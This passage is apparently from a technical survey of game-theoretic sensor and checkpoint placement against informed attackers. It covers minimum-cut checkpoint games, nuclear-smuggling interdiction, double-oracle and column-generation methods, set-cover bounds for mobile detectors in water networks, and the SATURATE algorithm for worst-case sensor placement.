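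*Strategic Security Placement in Network Domains with Applications to Transit Security*, a 2009 paper by Tsai, Yin and colleagues, gives a short proof for $r$ perfect checkpoints, where $r$ is at most $k$. Every route crosses the minimum cut at least once, so placing checkpoints on $r$ of its $k$ links at random catches the attacker with probability at least $r/k$. A network whose minimum cut has $k$ links also contains $k$ routes that share no link. If the attacker picks one of these routes at random, $r$ checkpoints can block at most $r$ of them, so he is caught with probability at most $r/k$. The game value is therefore $r/k$. The result also holds with several entrances, or several targets of equal value, because the planner can merge the entrances into one and the targets into one before looking for the cut.

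The solution changes if detection is imperfect, as Washburn and Wood allow. With only one inspector, the chances of detection along a route add up, because he can never be on two links in the same night. The defender makes every link in the cut equally risky by visiting link $e$ in proportion to $1/p_e$, and she detects the attacker with probability

$$\frac{1}{\sum_{e\in\text{cut}}1/p_e}.$$

The defender chooses the cut that makes the chance of detection largest. If the sensor caught only half the attackers who passed it on the back stair, she would keep it there two nights in three and detect one attacker in three on either route. A planner concerned with random traffic would instead avoid the link where the sensor works badly.

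Baïou and Barahona (2016) give fast algorithms for finding both players' best strategies in a game of this kind. They use the attacker's probability of success to measure how well a network resists attack.

### Smugglers with different starting points

Some defenders face an attacker whose route is a choice but whose starting point is, for planning purposes, random. Morton, Pan and Saeger built such a model in 2007 for radiation sensors at border crossings, which detect smuggled nuclear material. The defender installs sensors at customs checkpoints, a smuggler appears, and he picks the route with the highest non-detection probability. If scenario $\omega$, such as a particular origin and destination, has probability $\pi_\omega$ and leaves him a set of routes $R_\omega$, she solves

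$$\min_{x}\;\sum_{\omega}\pi_\omega\,\max_{r\in R_\omega}q_r(x),$$

where $x$ is her placement. The sum treats the scenario as a random event, and the maximum treats the route as a best response.

Suppose 70% of smugglers can reach crossing A or crossing B, and the other 30% can reach only crossing C. In the past, everyone in the first group used A. A planner who relies on past traffic puts her only detector at A and expects to catch 70% of smugglers, but she catches none because the first group switches to B. She would catch 30% by putting the detector at C, even though C was less busy than A.

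With two perfect detectors, the best placement is A and B, which catches 70%. If a planner had already installed one at C, adding a second at A or B would not help. She would stay at 30% unless she moved the first detector or bought two more instead of one.

Later models relax the assumption that the smuggler sees the network exactly as the defender does. In *Securing a border under asymmetric information* (2014), the defender's picture of the system differs from the smuggler's and is probably more accurate. The smuggler chooses a route based on his own beliefs, and the defender uses her information to calculate his chance of getting through. If he thinks the detectors at two crossings catch 40% and 50% of smugglers, he picks the first. If that detector really catches 70%, he gets through only 30% of the time. *Network deployment of radiation detectors with physics‐based detection probability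 calculations* estimates detection probabilities by simulating how radiation travels, and treats the way a smuggler selects his route as unknown to the defender. Her scenarios can therefore include both an informed smuggler and one who follows habit.

### Checkpoints and targets of unequal value

Minimum cuts no longer solve the problem when targets differ in value, because the defender may want to guard one target more closely than another on the same road. Tsai and colleagues replaced the cut with a linear program. Let $x_e$ be the probability of a checkpoint on link $e$, and let $g_u$ be the estimated chance of catching the attacker before he gets beyond point $u$. With $r$ checkpoints and targets $i$ worth $v_i$, the defender solves

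$$\min L\quad\text{subject to}\quad L\ge v_i(1-g_i),\qquad g_u\le g_s+x_e,\qquad \sum_e x_e\le r,$$

where the middle condition holds for every link $e$ from $s$ to $u$, each $g$ is zero at the entrances, and all probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The program stays small however many routes there are, because it contains one condition per link instead of one per route.

Its weakness is that it adds up the checkpoint probabilities along a route. The sum is exact with a single checkpoint. With two or more, it can overstate the chance of catching the attacker, because more than one may be on his route on the same night and only the first he reaches catches him.

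Tsai and colleagues show the effect in a network where three parallel links lead from the entrance to a target worth 1, and one further link leads from there to a target worth 2. The defender has two checkpoints. The linear program puts a checkpoint on each parallel link with probability 0.6 and on the last link with probability 0.2, for a predicted loss of 0.40. No random choice among real placements can achieve this, because whenever one checkpoint is on the last link, the other has to be on a parallel link, and one route to the second target is then checked twice. The lowest achievable loss is 0.44, with checkpoints on each pair of parallel links two nights in nine, and on the last link and each parallel link one night in nine.

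With the program's probabilities, the defender can limit her loss in this network to 0.53, below the minimum of 0.80 that Jain and colleagues argue for. She does this by evenly varying which parallel link she pairs with the last link, which catches an attacker bound for the far target 73% of the time. If she always pairs the last link with the same parallel link, she loses 0.80.

Their more general point is correct. If the far target is worth 100 instead of 2, the program predicts a loss of about 0.50, but the defender loses at least 16.9 under any placement odds that match its probabilities. She could hold her loss to 0.67 by always keeping one checkpoint on the last link and moving the other among the parallel links. As the far target's value grows, the program's error grows without limit.

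This is consistent with a guarantee that Tsai and colleagues prove. If the defender draws each checkpoint independently, using the program's probabilities divided by $r$, she achieves at least a fraction $1-(1-1/r)^r$ of the best possible result, which is 75% for two checkpoints. They measure the result as the total value of the targets minus the expected loss. The targets in the example are worth 101 in total, so a plan can meet the guarantee and still lose about 25. Like the guarantee for greedy placement against random events, this one puts only a weak limit on the remaining harm.

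How often the error matters depends on the network. Tsai and colleagues found that the program matched the exact solution in 84% of 1,000 small random networks. But they drew both the number of links and the number of checkpoints from 1 to 20, so many of those networks must have had enough checkpoints to block every link. They also applied the program to a simplified map of the Seoul subway with 46 stations, where a checkpoint stood for police on the trains between two stations. With 15 targets worth 75 in all, the predicted loss was 7.3 with three checkpoints, 1.5 with ten and zero with 15. These predictions may be too low, since nobody could solve the same cases exactly to check them.

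*Urban Security* (Tsai, Yin and colleagues, 2010), by the same group, adapted the method to police checkpoints on city roads and added better ways of turning link probabilities into checkpoint placements. Jain and colleagues tested one of these on road maps of southern Mumbai, with two checkpoints and three targets worth an average of 500 each. It gave a suboptimal plan in 90% of trials on networks of 45 junctions and in all trials on networks of 129. The average extra loss was 215 on the smaller networks and 250 on the larger ones, about half the average value of a target.

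### Adding placements and routes as needed

Jain and colleagues solve the game exactly without listing every placement and route. Their double-oracle method starts with a few of each and solves the small game they form. A routine called an oracle then searches all possible placements for one that would do better against the attacker's current odds, and a second oracle searches all possible routes for one that would do better against the defender's. The method adds whatever the oracles find, solves the enlarged game, and repeats until neither oracle finds an improvement. The two strategies are then best responses to each other in the full game as well, so they form a Nash equilibrium.

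In the vault example, start with the sensor at the first door and an attacker who uses that door.

| Placements in the game | Routes in the game | Attacker's success in this game | What an oracle adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First door | First door | 0% | Route by the stair |
| First door | First door, stair | 100% | Sensor on the stair |
| First door, stair | First door, stair | 50% | Route by the second door |
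| First door, stair | All three | 100% | Sensor in the corridor |
| First door, stair, corridor | All three | 50% | Nothing |

The third game already has the right value, but its solution is wrong. It puts half the defender's coverage at the first door, and an attacker who can use the second door gets past it. The defender needs coverage in the corridor, which covers both doors.

The best responses also show how much the defender's plan can still improve. The attacker's best response to her current odds gives the most she can lose with them, and her best response to his odds gives a loss that no plan can get below. In one test with 50 junctions and two checkpoints, the gap between these bounds was within 1% of the highest target value after about 210 rounds, while the exact solution took 310.

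The defender's oracle has to choose a few links that block as many of the attacker's likely routes as possible, which amounts to covering a set with as few subsets as possible. The attacker's oracle has to find one route that avoids as many of the defender's possible placements as it can. Jain and colleagues prove that both tasks are NP-hard even with a single entrance and a single target. On a Mumbai network with 252 junctions, the method took 17 seconds for one checkpoint and about nine and a half hours for four, and they considered it not yet ready for the city's police to use. Later methods of the same kind can handle the whole city's road network, which has 9,503 junctions.

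### Why one sensor at a time fails

Lin and colleagues add several practical limits to the route-choice model. Each link can hold one of several types of sensor, which differ in price, detection probability and false alarms. A sensor can process its data locally or send them to a server with limited capacity. The defender must stay within her budget, the server's capacity and a limit on the chance of any false alarm. The attacker may strike several targets at once by separate routes, and he skips any target where he expects to lose.

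This game, like the one with one camera and two equal rooms, may have no stable pair of fixed choices. Suppose two separate routes lead to two targets and the defender has one perfect sensor. An undetected attack is worth 3 to the attacker and −1 to the defender, and a detected attack is worth −1 to the attacker and 1 to the defender. In one mixed equilibrium, she watches each route half the time and he uses each route half the time. Her expected payoff is then 0, compared with −1 if he sees where the sensor is and takes the other route.

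When the attacker does see the placement, Dijkstra's algorithm quickly finds his best reply to it. Finding the defender's best placement is NP-hard, even when the sensors are identical and perfect and only their number is limited. The difficulty comes from choosing which targets to protect. Suppose nine links lead to each target, some from the direction of the entrance and some from neighbouring targets. The defender needs 27 sensors to seal off three targets that have no links between them. If each of the three is linked to both of the others, she needs only 21, because a link between two protected targets needs no sensor. Deciding whether 21 sensors can protect three targets therefore means finding out whether the network contains three targets that are all linked to one another. For larger groups, this is the clique problem, which is NP-hard.

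Lin and colleagues therefore offer RADAR, a search method without a guarantee. It starts with the strongest sensor on every link, which usually exceeds the budget. It then downgrades or removes sensors one at a time, preferring changes that bring the plan closest to its limits for the smallest loss of payoff. Once the plan is affordable, it tries upgrades and swaps between links and keeps any that help. It evaluates each placement against the attacker's best reply.

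The test compared RADAR with a greedy planner that starts with no sensors and stops as soon as no single upgrade helps. It covered 500 small artificial networks, each with seven sets of resource limits, for a total of 3,500 cases. The gap in the table is the shortfall from the best possible payoff, as a percentage of the range of payoffs the defender could get.

| Method | Found the best placement | Mean gap | Largest gap |
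|---|---|---|---|
| **RADAR** | 47.3% | 3.64% | 48.4% |
| **RADAR without the final upgrades and swaps** | 23.1% | 8.71% | 75.5% |
| **Greedy addition** | 14.4% | 42.85% | 78.0% |

The greedy planner did worst on diamond-shaped networks, where the attacker repeatedly chooses between two branches. Its mean gap on the eight-link diamonds was 74%, and it never found the best placement on diamonds of either size. It seems to have placed no sensors on them. According to the records, it evaluated five placements on the four-link diamonds and nine on the eight-link ones, just enough to check the empty network and one sensor on each link.

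She would stop for the same reason as the planner who buys cameras one by one for two equal rooms. A sensor with a detection probability of 0.76 on one branch leaves the attacker's chance of success at 100%. Adding a second sensor on the other branch cuts it to 24%. Greedy placement did not have this problem in the water networks, where the events were random.

Part of the gap comes from the stopping rule. A greedy planner who had to spend her whole budget might choose the second branch by luck, but it would score no higher than any other link. Someone who buys sensors over several years has the same difficulty. She can avoid it by planning a complete cut in advance and accepting that the sensors will do little against an informed attacker until the last one is in place. RADAR avoids it by starting from a network in which every route is already guarded.

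The percentages would probably differ on real networks. The largest networks in the comparison had only eight points, because Lin and colleagues had to list every placement to find the best one. The mean gap for greedy addition ranged from 22% to 74% across the five kinds of network, and was smallest on the largest irregular networks. The records also omit the basic budgets and the rule that generated the payoffs, so nobody can tell how typical the cases are. RADAR's placement was sometimes far from the best. On networks this small, the defender could have tried every placement, which took about 19 milliseconds on average.

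### When the attacker cannot see the draw

Hiding the randomly drawn sensor placement from the attacker usually helps the defender, but it makes the attacker's best route much harder to calculate. Lin and colleagues show why with a two-stage route. At each stage, the attacker takes a left or a right branch. Each night, perfect sensors watch either both left branches or both right branches, with equal probability. The attacker knows these odds but not that night's placement.

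| Route | True non-detection probability | Product of the links' separate probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Left, left** | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Left, right** | 0 | 0.25 |
| **Right, left** | 0 | 0.25 |
| **Right, right** | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Each branch is open half the time, but an attacker who changes sides always meets a sensor because the draw puts the sensors on the same side. Multiplying the branch probabilities misses this and makes all four routes appear equally good. The sensors may work independently once they are in place, but their positions are linked, as their failures would be if they shared a fault.

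No set of link lengths can describe this defence. For "left, left" and "right, right" to have a probability of 0.5, all four links would need factors above zero. The products for the two crossed routes would then also be above zero, when they have to be zero. Dijkstra's algorithm therefore cannot find the best reply to this defence. The example illustrates the attacker's calculation but is a poor plan for the defender, who could stop the attacker every night by putting the same two sensors on both branches of one stage.

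Lin and colleagues prove that finding the attacker's best route against hidden placements is NP-hard, even with one target. They also prove that finding the defender's best placement probabilities is NP-hard, using a case in which every target is worth attacking even with a sensor in the way, so the attacker always strikes all of them. The defender then only has to choose the most valuable set of sensors that fits her budget. This is already hard when prices differ, so the proof does not depend on randomising.

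Their method for the hidden draw, RGR, works like the double oracle but replaces the exact oracles with faster searches. RADAR proposes new placements. The proposed routes are the best route against each of the defender's current placements, taken separately, and the shortest routes when each link's length is averaged over those placements. RGR then calculates the true non-detection probability of every proposed route and keeps the best.

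Neither source of candidate routes is reliable alone. In the two-stage example, the averaged lengths are infinite on every link, while the separate placements lead to the two good routes. In tests on 1,000 randomised defences, the separate placements produced a best reply only about 54% of the time. The averaged lengths did so 98.6% of the time with eight candidate routes per target, and both sources together 99.2%. A defender should therefore not rely on the theoretical difficulty of finding a best reply to protect her, at least in a small network.

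If the defender commits first, RGR also needs to know which new placements are worth adding. Suppose the current plan leads the attacker to choose attack $a^*$. Solving the linear program for that plan also gives each alternative attack $a'$ a price $\eta_{a'}$, which measures how much the defender would gain if she could relax the requirement that he prefer $a^*$ to $a'$. The score of a new placement $z$ is

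$$F(z)=U_D(z,a^*)+\sum_{a'}\eta_{a'}\bigl[U_A(z,a^*)-U_A(z,a')\bigr],$$

where $U_D$ and $U_A$ are the two players' payoffs. A placement earns a high score by giving her a good result against $a^*$, or by making the alternatives less attractive to him. It can improve the current plan only if its score exceeds the payoff she already gets. Operations researchers call this column generation, because each new placement adds a column to the linear program.

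On 500 small networks, RGR's payoffs differed from those of the full game by an average of 0.47% of the payoff range when the players moved simultaneously, and 0.43% when the defender committed first. Even on the smallest diamonds, where RGR always found the attacker's best route, its payoffs were off by 2.1% on average, so the restricted game must have lacked something else, perhaps a useful placement. In one simultaneous game the difference was 15.7%, although the search had found no further improvement for either player. The full game may have had a second equilibrium with a different payoff, but RGR can also stop too early. On irregular networks with ten points, where the exact answer could not be calculated, the simultaneous version finished only 87 of 100 runs.

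## Movable detectors that each watch several places

A gas or water utility can move a portable detector to a new location before each inspection, and the detector may watch several pipes at once from there. Suppose the defender has one perfect detector for five pipes. The detector watches pipes 1, 2 and 3 from location A, only pipe 4 from location B, and only pipe 5 from location C.

| Plan | Random failures detected, if all pipes are equally likely to fail | Informed attacks detected |
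|---|---|---|
| **Always at A** | 60% | 0% |
| **Each location a third of the time** | 33% | 33% |

If the attacker knows that the detector never leaves A, he attacks pipe 4 or 5. If the defender picks one of the three locations at random before each inspection, she watches each pipe a third of the time. No plan can detect his attacks more often than that, because he can choose at random among pipes 1, 4 and 5, and no location watches two of those. The detector therefore spends no more time at A than at B, although A watches three times as many pipes. Keeping the detector at A detects more events than moving it at random only if more than five in nine events are random failures.

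### Covers and packings

*Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks*, by Dahan, Sela and Amin, extends this reasoning to networks where detectors at different locations can monitor some of the same components. The defender has $b$ perfect detectors, and the attacker can strike several components at once. The game is zero-sum, and the attacker's payoff is the number of attacks that go undetected. The detection rate is the expected share of attacks that the defender detects.

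A set cover is a group of locations that together watch every component. The smallest has $n^*$ locations. A set packing is a group of components chosen so that no location watches more than one of them. The largest has $m^*$ components. In the five-pipe example, A, B and C form the smallest cover, and pipes 1, 4 and 5 form a largest packing, so $n^*$ and $m^*$ are both 3. In any network, $m^*$ is at most $n^*$, because a cover needs a separate location for each component of a packing.

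The defender arranges the $n^*$ locations of a smallest cover in a circle, draws a starting point at random, and places her detectors at $b$ consecutive locations. With ten locations and four detectors, she might use locations 1 to 4, or 2 to 5, or 10, 1, 2 and 3. Each location gets a detector in four of the ten possible placements. Since every component is within range of at least one location in the cover, she watches each component with probability at least $b/n^*$. She randomizes over only ten of the 210 ways to choose four locations out of ten.

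The attacker spreads his attacks evenly over a largest packing. A detector can watch at most one of its components, so $b$ detectors watch at most $b$ of them, and on average the defender detects at most a share $b/m^*$ of his attacks. The equilibrium detection rate $r$ therefore satisfies

$$\frac{b}{n^*}\;\le\; r\;\le\;\frac{b}{m^*}.$$

These bounds hold if $b$ is smaller than $n^*$ and the number of attacks is smaller than $m^*$. A defender with $n^*$ or more detectors could watch everything at once, and an attacker making more than $m^*$ attacks would have to strike some components outside the packing.

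If $n^*=10$ and $m^*=8$, four detectors catch between 40% and 50% of the attacks. The bounds also help find the fewest detectors that reach a target detection rate, which is the planning problem Dahan and colleagues set out to solve. In this network, a 50% target requires at least four detectors, and five are enough.

When $n^*=m^*$, as in the five-pipe example, the bounds are equal and both plans are optimal. But $n^*$ can exceed $m^*$ when monitoring sets overlap. Suppose three pipes form a loop with three junctions, and a detector at a junction watches the two pipes that meet there. Covering the loop takes detectors at two junctions, but a packing can include only one of its pipes, because any two share a junction. A network with two such loops and six isolated pipes, each with its own detector location, has $n^*=10$ and $m^*=8$.

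In this network, the circular plan detects 40% of attacks on the isolated pipes. The defender can do better by spending less time on the loops. She watches each isolated pipe four times in nine, and puts a detector on each loop two times in three, at a junction drawn at random. That detector watches two of the loop's three pipes, so she watches each of them with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The plan uses

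$$6\times\tfrac49+2\times\tfrac23=4$$

detectors, and she can arrange the draw so that it always uses exactly four. Her detection rate is then 4/9, or about 44%. The attacker can hold her to that rate by striking each isolated pipe twice as often as each pipe in a loop, which makes every detector location equally useful to her.

### How many attacks to expect

Neither bound depends on the number of attacks, as long as that number is less than $m^*$. Dahan and colleagues prove that the exact detection rate does not depend on it either.

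This is because the attacker gains nothing by attacking any one component with certainty. Suppose he always attacked pipe 1. Whenever the defender left that pipe unwatched, she could catch the attack there by moving any one of her detectors. She would leave it unwatched only if each of her $b$ detectors was already catching, on average, at least one attack that the others missed, for a total of at least $b$ detections. But he can hold her to $bk/m^*$ detections, which is fewer than $b$, by spreading $k$ attacks over a packing. She would therefore always watch pipe 1, and he would do better to attack something else.

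In equilibrium, enough components share the lowest coverage in the network that the attacker can make all his attacks on them, so the detection rate equals that coverage. The defender's task is to make the lowest coverage as high as possible, whether he attacks once or several times. If she knows only that there will be fewer than $m^*$ attacks, she can plan for one.

With more attacks than that, her best plan can change. The table gives the results for the five-pipe example, where $m^*=3$.

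| Number of attacks | Best plan | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| **1 or 2** | Each location a third of the time | 33% |
| **3** | Either this or always at A | 33% |
| **4** | Always at A | 50% |
| **5** | Always at A | 60% |

An attacker with four attacks can strike pipes 4 and 5, but his other two attacks must hit pipes that A watches. With five attacks he strikes every pipe, so knowing the detector's location no longer helps him. The defender's best plan and her detection rate are then the same as for random failures.

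### Covering a real network

Finding a smallest cover is NP-hard but often manageable in practice. McCann and Dahan (2022), in *Network Inspection Using Heterogeneous Sensors for Detecting Strategic Attacks*, report that solvers can find smallest covers for networks with more than 100,000 nodes and components. Dahan and colleagues tested their method on 13 water networks and concluded that a utility can protect a large network well with few detectors.

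A few detectors are enough because the cover is small. In a Kentucky distribution network with 420 possible detector locations and 492 vulnerable components, McCann and Dahan found a cover of only 19 locations. Ten perfect detectors moved around that cover would catch at least 10/19 (about 53%) of informed attacks, and 15 would catch at least 15/19 (about 79%).

### Detectors of different accuracy

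A utility may own good and bad detectors. McCann and Dahan give detector $k$ an accuracy $\lambda_k$, the probability that it detects an attack on a component it watches, and solve the game exactly when monitoring sets do not overlap. If there are few attacks, the defender moves all her detectors over all $n$ locations so that every component has the same chance of detection:

$$r=\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_b}{n}.$$

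If the number of attacks is smaller than $n$ times the size of the smallest monitoring set, only the detectors' total accuracy matters. A detector with an accuracy of 0.9 and another with 0.1 work as well together as two with 0.5, because the attacker does not know which of them he will meet.

With more attacks, the defender starts to place her good detectors and her bad ones at different locations. In McCann and Dahan's example, five locations cover 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1 components. The defender has detectors with accuracies of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and the attacker strikes ten of the 16 components. He strikes all three components at the two smallest locations and spreads the other seven attacks over the three largest. She moves her three best detectors among the three largest locations, where she detects 60% of attacks. Her worst detector stays at the fourth location, and the fifth gets none.

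The table compares this plan with two others. The fixed plan puts the best detector at the largest location, the next best at the second largest, and so on.

| Plan | Random failures detected | One informed attack | Ten informed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All four fixed** | 53% | 0% | 35% |
| **All four moved over all five locations** | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| **Three moved, worst one fixed** | 51% | 0% | 46% |

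The third plan is nearly as good as the fixed one against random failures and the best of the three against ten attacks. But it fails completely against an attacker who strikes once, because he can choose the one component the defender never watches. A defender who is unsure how many attacks to expect should hesitate to leave even a very small location unwatched.

When monitoring sets overlap, McCann and Dahan start from a smallest cover and assign each component to only one of the locations that can watch it. They then use the solution for sets that do not overlap. They tested this on the Kentucky network with one attack and up to ten detectors, whose accuracies fell in steps of 0.05 from 1 to 0.55. The ten detectors have a total accuracy of 7.75, so the plan detects at least 7.75/19, or 41%, of attacks. The plan took about 0.11 seconds to compute for any number of detectors, while the time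 for an exact solution grew exponentially. Its results were close to the best possible, but the gap widened as detectors were added, because the exact solution can coordinate detectors that watch the same component from different places and the cover plan does not.

A detector's accuracy can also vary by location, and the defender then places it more often where it works badly, as she did with the sensor on the back stair. Bahamondes and Dahan combine location-specific accuracy with overlapping monitoring sets, so the detection rate depends on more than how often each location has a detector. Suppose two locations watch the same pipe, a detector at either one catches half the attacks on it, and each location has a detector half the time. If the defender uses both locations on the same nights, she detects 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5% of attacks on the pipe. If she uses them on different nights, she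 detects 50%. She therefore has to choose a probability for each combination of detector locations.

Bahamondes and Dahan prove that even choosing the best single placement against known attack odds is NP-hard, and remains so with only one attack, equal accuracies and no component within range of more than two locations. A pipe network has this form when detectors at junctions watch the adjoining pipes, because each pipe has two ends.

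However, they describe a method by Krause, Roper and Golovin that builds a good randomised plan from approximate answers to this problem. It starts by treating every component as equally likely to be attacked and adds detectors greedily to get a good placement against those odds. It then raises the odds for the components that the placement protects least, finds a new placement, and repeats. The defender picks one of the resulting placements at random. For example, on a loop of three pipes with one detector, the pipe that the first placement misses becomes the most likely target in the next round, so the detector moves to one of that pipe's ends.

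The greedy guarantee for random events also holds for this plan. Its worst-case detection rate is at least 63% of the best possible rate, minus an error that the defender can make as small as she likes by using more rounds. There is no such guarantee for permanently fixed sensors. This guarantee, like the earlier one, covers only detected attacks. For the number of missed attacks, Bahamondes and Dahan obtain guarantees that depend on how much the detectors' coverage overlaps, and they prove that no guarantee is possible in the extreme case.

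### Components of different importance

So far every component has been worth the same. Milošević, Dahan and colleagues (2019), in *A Network Monitoring Game with Heterogeneous Component Criticality Levels*, let the loss from an undetected attack vary. If monitoring sets do not overlap and the attacker strikes once, what matters about a location is the value of its most valuable component. The defender ranks the locations by that value, $w_1\ge w_2\ge\dots$, and spreads $b$ perfect detectors over the first $p$ of them with probabilities

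$$c_j=1-\frac{L}{w_j},\qquad L=\frac{p-b}{\sum_{i=1}^{p}1/w_i}.$$

Here $L$ is her expected loss, and $p$ is the largest number of locations for which no probability is negative. This is the same levelling rule as for separate targets, with each location treated as the best target it watches.

Suppose pipe 5 in the first example is worth 2 and the other four are worth 1 each. The three pipes within range of A are worth 3 in total, so A is the best fixed location if all pipes are equally likely to fail, but against an informed attacker, the detector should be at A only a fifth of the time.

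| Plan | Time at A, B and C | Loss per random failure | Loss from an informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best against random failures** | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.6 | 2 |
| **Best against an informed attacker** | 20%, 20%, 60% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A location with many minor components is a good place for a detector when failures are accidental, but the number of components doesn't help an attacker who can strike only once. The defender leaves a target unwatched if it is worth less than the attacker can expect elsewhere, so she would leave pipe 4 unwatched if it were worth only 0.3.

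This model assumes that the attacker values each component as the defender does. Bahamondes Pizarro's *Strategic resource coordination for detecting illegal activity* solves a related game in which the two sides value locations differently but each location holds only one item.

When components differ in value and the monitored sets overlap, an even rotation over a smallest cover can be a poor plan because it protects a trivial pipe as much as a vital one. Milošević and colleagues find that it works well when the components are similar in value and gets worse as the gap between the highest and lowest values widens. Their later paper, *Strategic Monitoring of Networked Systems with Heterogeneous Security Levels* (Milošević, Dahan and colleagues, 2023), lets the defender leave out components of low enough value. Its method chooses which locations to use and how often to use each one, treating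 every location as if it watched only its most valuable component. A matching version of the packing argument limits how much better any other plan could be. If all components have the same value, the method's guarantee and this upper limit reduce to $b/n^*$ and $b/m^*$.

Treating locations this way can waste the overlap between them. In Milošević and colleagues' small example network, three locations are in a row. The middle one shares a component worth 0.8 with each neighbour. Each location also covers a component worth 0.5 that no other location covers, and each outer location covers another worth 0.2.

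If the defender has one detector, the method predicts a loss of 0.53 from dividing its time equally among the locations. It therefore ranks this plan below those that leave out a location, which let the attacker gain 0.5. Equal division is actually much better than predicted. The detector watches each shared component two-thirds of the time, so the attacker's expected gain there is only 0.27. His best option is to attack one of the three components worth 0.5, for an expected gain of 0.33. No plan can do better, because he can choose at random among those three components and the detector cannot watch two of them from any location.

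The method did much better in tests on larger systems. Milošević and colleagues applied it to contamination in ky5, a Kentucky water network with 496 pipes and 420 possible sensor locations. They assigned importance to the pipes at random and measured protection on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the defender always watches the pipe. On average, the method protected the weakest pipe 3.6% less than the optimal plans did. Its plans never used more than 20 locations, whereas the optimal plans used up to 180. A utility that has to send crews to move the detectors might reasonably accept 3.6% less protection in exchange for far fewer places to visit.

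Their other test used a model of a power system with 3,037 possible sensor locations and 1,042 components open to attack. They gave each method ten minutes.

| Sensors | Gap, cover method | Gap, column generation | Locations used, cover method | Locations used, column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50** | 0% | 0% | 223 | 373 |
| **150** | 0% | 1.1% | 328 | 981 |
| **300** | 0% | 24% | 344 | 1,086 |

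Given enough time, column generation would reach the best plan, but with 300 sensors it was still far from that plan when time ran out. The cover method took less than three minutes in every case, and the packing limit proved that its plans were optimal. A planner can run the same check on her own network. If the two limits are close, she can use the simple plan. If they are far apart, she can improve it by using it as the starting point for column generation.

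## Fixed sensors that must hold up in the worst case

A contamination sensor built into a water main stays in one place for years. The defender can't count on keeping its location secret for that long, so she should assume that an informed attacker knows it. Since randomising does not help against such an attacker, she has to find a single placement that limits the damage his best attack can do.

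Suppose she lists the scenarios an attacker could cause, and $F_i(A)$ is the benefit of placement $A$ in scenario $i$, such as the number of people it protects. Against random events she would maximise the average benefit. Now, with $k$ sensors, she maximises the smallest:

$$\max_{|A|\le k}\;\min_i\;F_i(A).$$

Maximising the smallest benefit across scenarios is the right objective if every scenario would do the same harm without sensors. Suppose, though, that one contamination would sicken 10 people and another 1,000, and that a placement protects 5 people in the first case and 600 in the second. The smallest benefit is 5, but an attacker who wants to do the most harm would choose the second contamination, which still sickens 400. When harms differ, the defender should minimise the largest remaining harm, $u_i-F_i(A)$, where $u_i$ is the harm scenario $i$ would do without sensors.

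### Why choosing sensors one at a time fails

In the earlier six-event example, a greedy planner with two sensors placed them at Z and X and detected five of the six events, which is 83% of the best possible average. Sensors at X and Y would have detected all six. An informed attacker causes the one event that the sensors at Z and X miss, so the greedy placement's worst-case score is zero.

She might try to fix this by choosing each sensor for its effect on the worst case. *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives* (Krause, McMahan and colleagues, 2007) shows that this can fail just as badly. Its example has two scenarios and four locations. A sensor at $s_1$ is worth 1 in the first scenario and nothing in the second, and a sensor at $s_2$ is the reverse. Sensors at $t_1$ and $t_2$ are each worth a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ (0.01 in the table) in a scenario that has no better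 sensor.

| Placement | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $t_1$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| $t_1$ and $t_2$ | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| $s_1$ and $s_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The greedy planner starts with $t_1$, because neither $s_1$ nor $s_2$ raises the worst-case score by itself. She then adds $t_2$ for the same reason and ends with a score of 0.02, while the best placement scores 1. The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the worse she does by comparison.

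Krause and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fraction of the best worst-case score, even a fraction that shrinks exponentially as the problem grows. For example, when sensors either detect a scenario or miss it, the worst-case score is 1 if the placement detects every scenario and 0 otherwise, so an algorithm that guaranteed even a billionth of the best score would have to find a perfect placement whenever one existed. That is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard.

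### SATURATE

Krause and colleagues get around this result by letting the planner use more than $k$ sensors. Their algorithm, SATURATE, starts by guessing a target $c$ for the worst-case score. It then caps the score of each of the $m$ scenarios at $c$ and takes the average:

$$\bar F_c(A)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min\{F_i(A),\,c\}.$$

The average equals $c$ only if every scenario scores at least $c$, because the cap stops a very good result in one scenario from making up for a poor result in another. Capping also preserves diminishing returns, so $\bar F_c$ is submodular, unlike the worst-case score, and the greedy method works well on it.

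SATURATE adds sensors greedily until the capped average reaches the target $c$. If this takes too many sensors, the algorithm tries a lower target. Otherwise, it keeps the placement and tries a higher one. Each trial halves the range in which the best target can lie, and Krause and colleagues usually needed only 10 to 15 trials.

In the four-location example, the first target is 0.5. A sensor at $s_1$ raises the capped average by 0.25 and one at $t_1$ raises it by 0.01, so SATURATE chooses $s_1$. The first scenario has now reached its cap, and SATURATE chooses $s_2$ next because it adds far more than $t_1$ or $t_2$ would. These two sensors meet the target, so the algorithm keeps raising the target towards 1 and ends with the best placement.

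If the scores are whole numbers, SATURATE finds a placement at least as good as the best one with $k$ sensors, using at most $\alpha k$ sensors, where

$$\alpha=1+\ln\Bigl(\max_s\sum_i F_i(\{s\})\Bigr).$$

The sum is the total score of a single sensor over all scenarios. In the six-event example, the best single sensor detects four events, so $\alpha$ is about 2.4 and a planner with a budget of two sensors may need up to four. SATURATE uses three, because it chooses Z first and then needs both X and Y. If it were limited to two sensors, it would give the wrong result that two sensors cannot detect all six events.

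If each of 3,424 scenarios is either detected or missed, the allowance $\alpha$ can be as high as 9.1, which would turn a budget of 20 sensors into 182. Krause and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the same result with an allowance smaller by any constant factor, unless every problem in NP can be solved in only slightly more than polynomial time. In their experiments they set $\alpha=1$, which gives up the guarantee but keeps to the sensor budget.

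A planner who cares about remaining harm caps scenario $i$ at $u_i-c$ instead of $c$ and looks for the smallest $c$ she can achieve. If sensors differ in price, the greedy step chooses the sensor with the largest gain per dollar, and the guarantee applies to the total cost.

### Average and worst case in water networks

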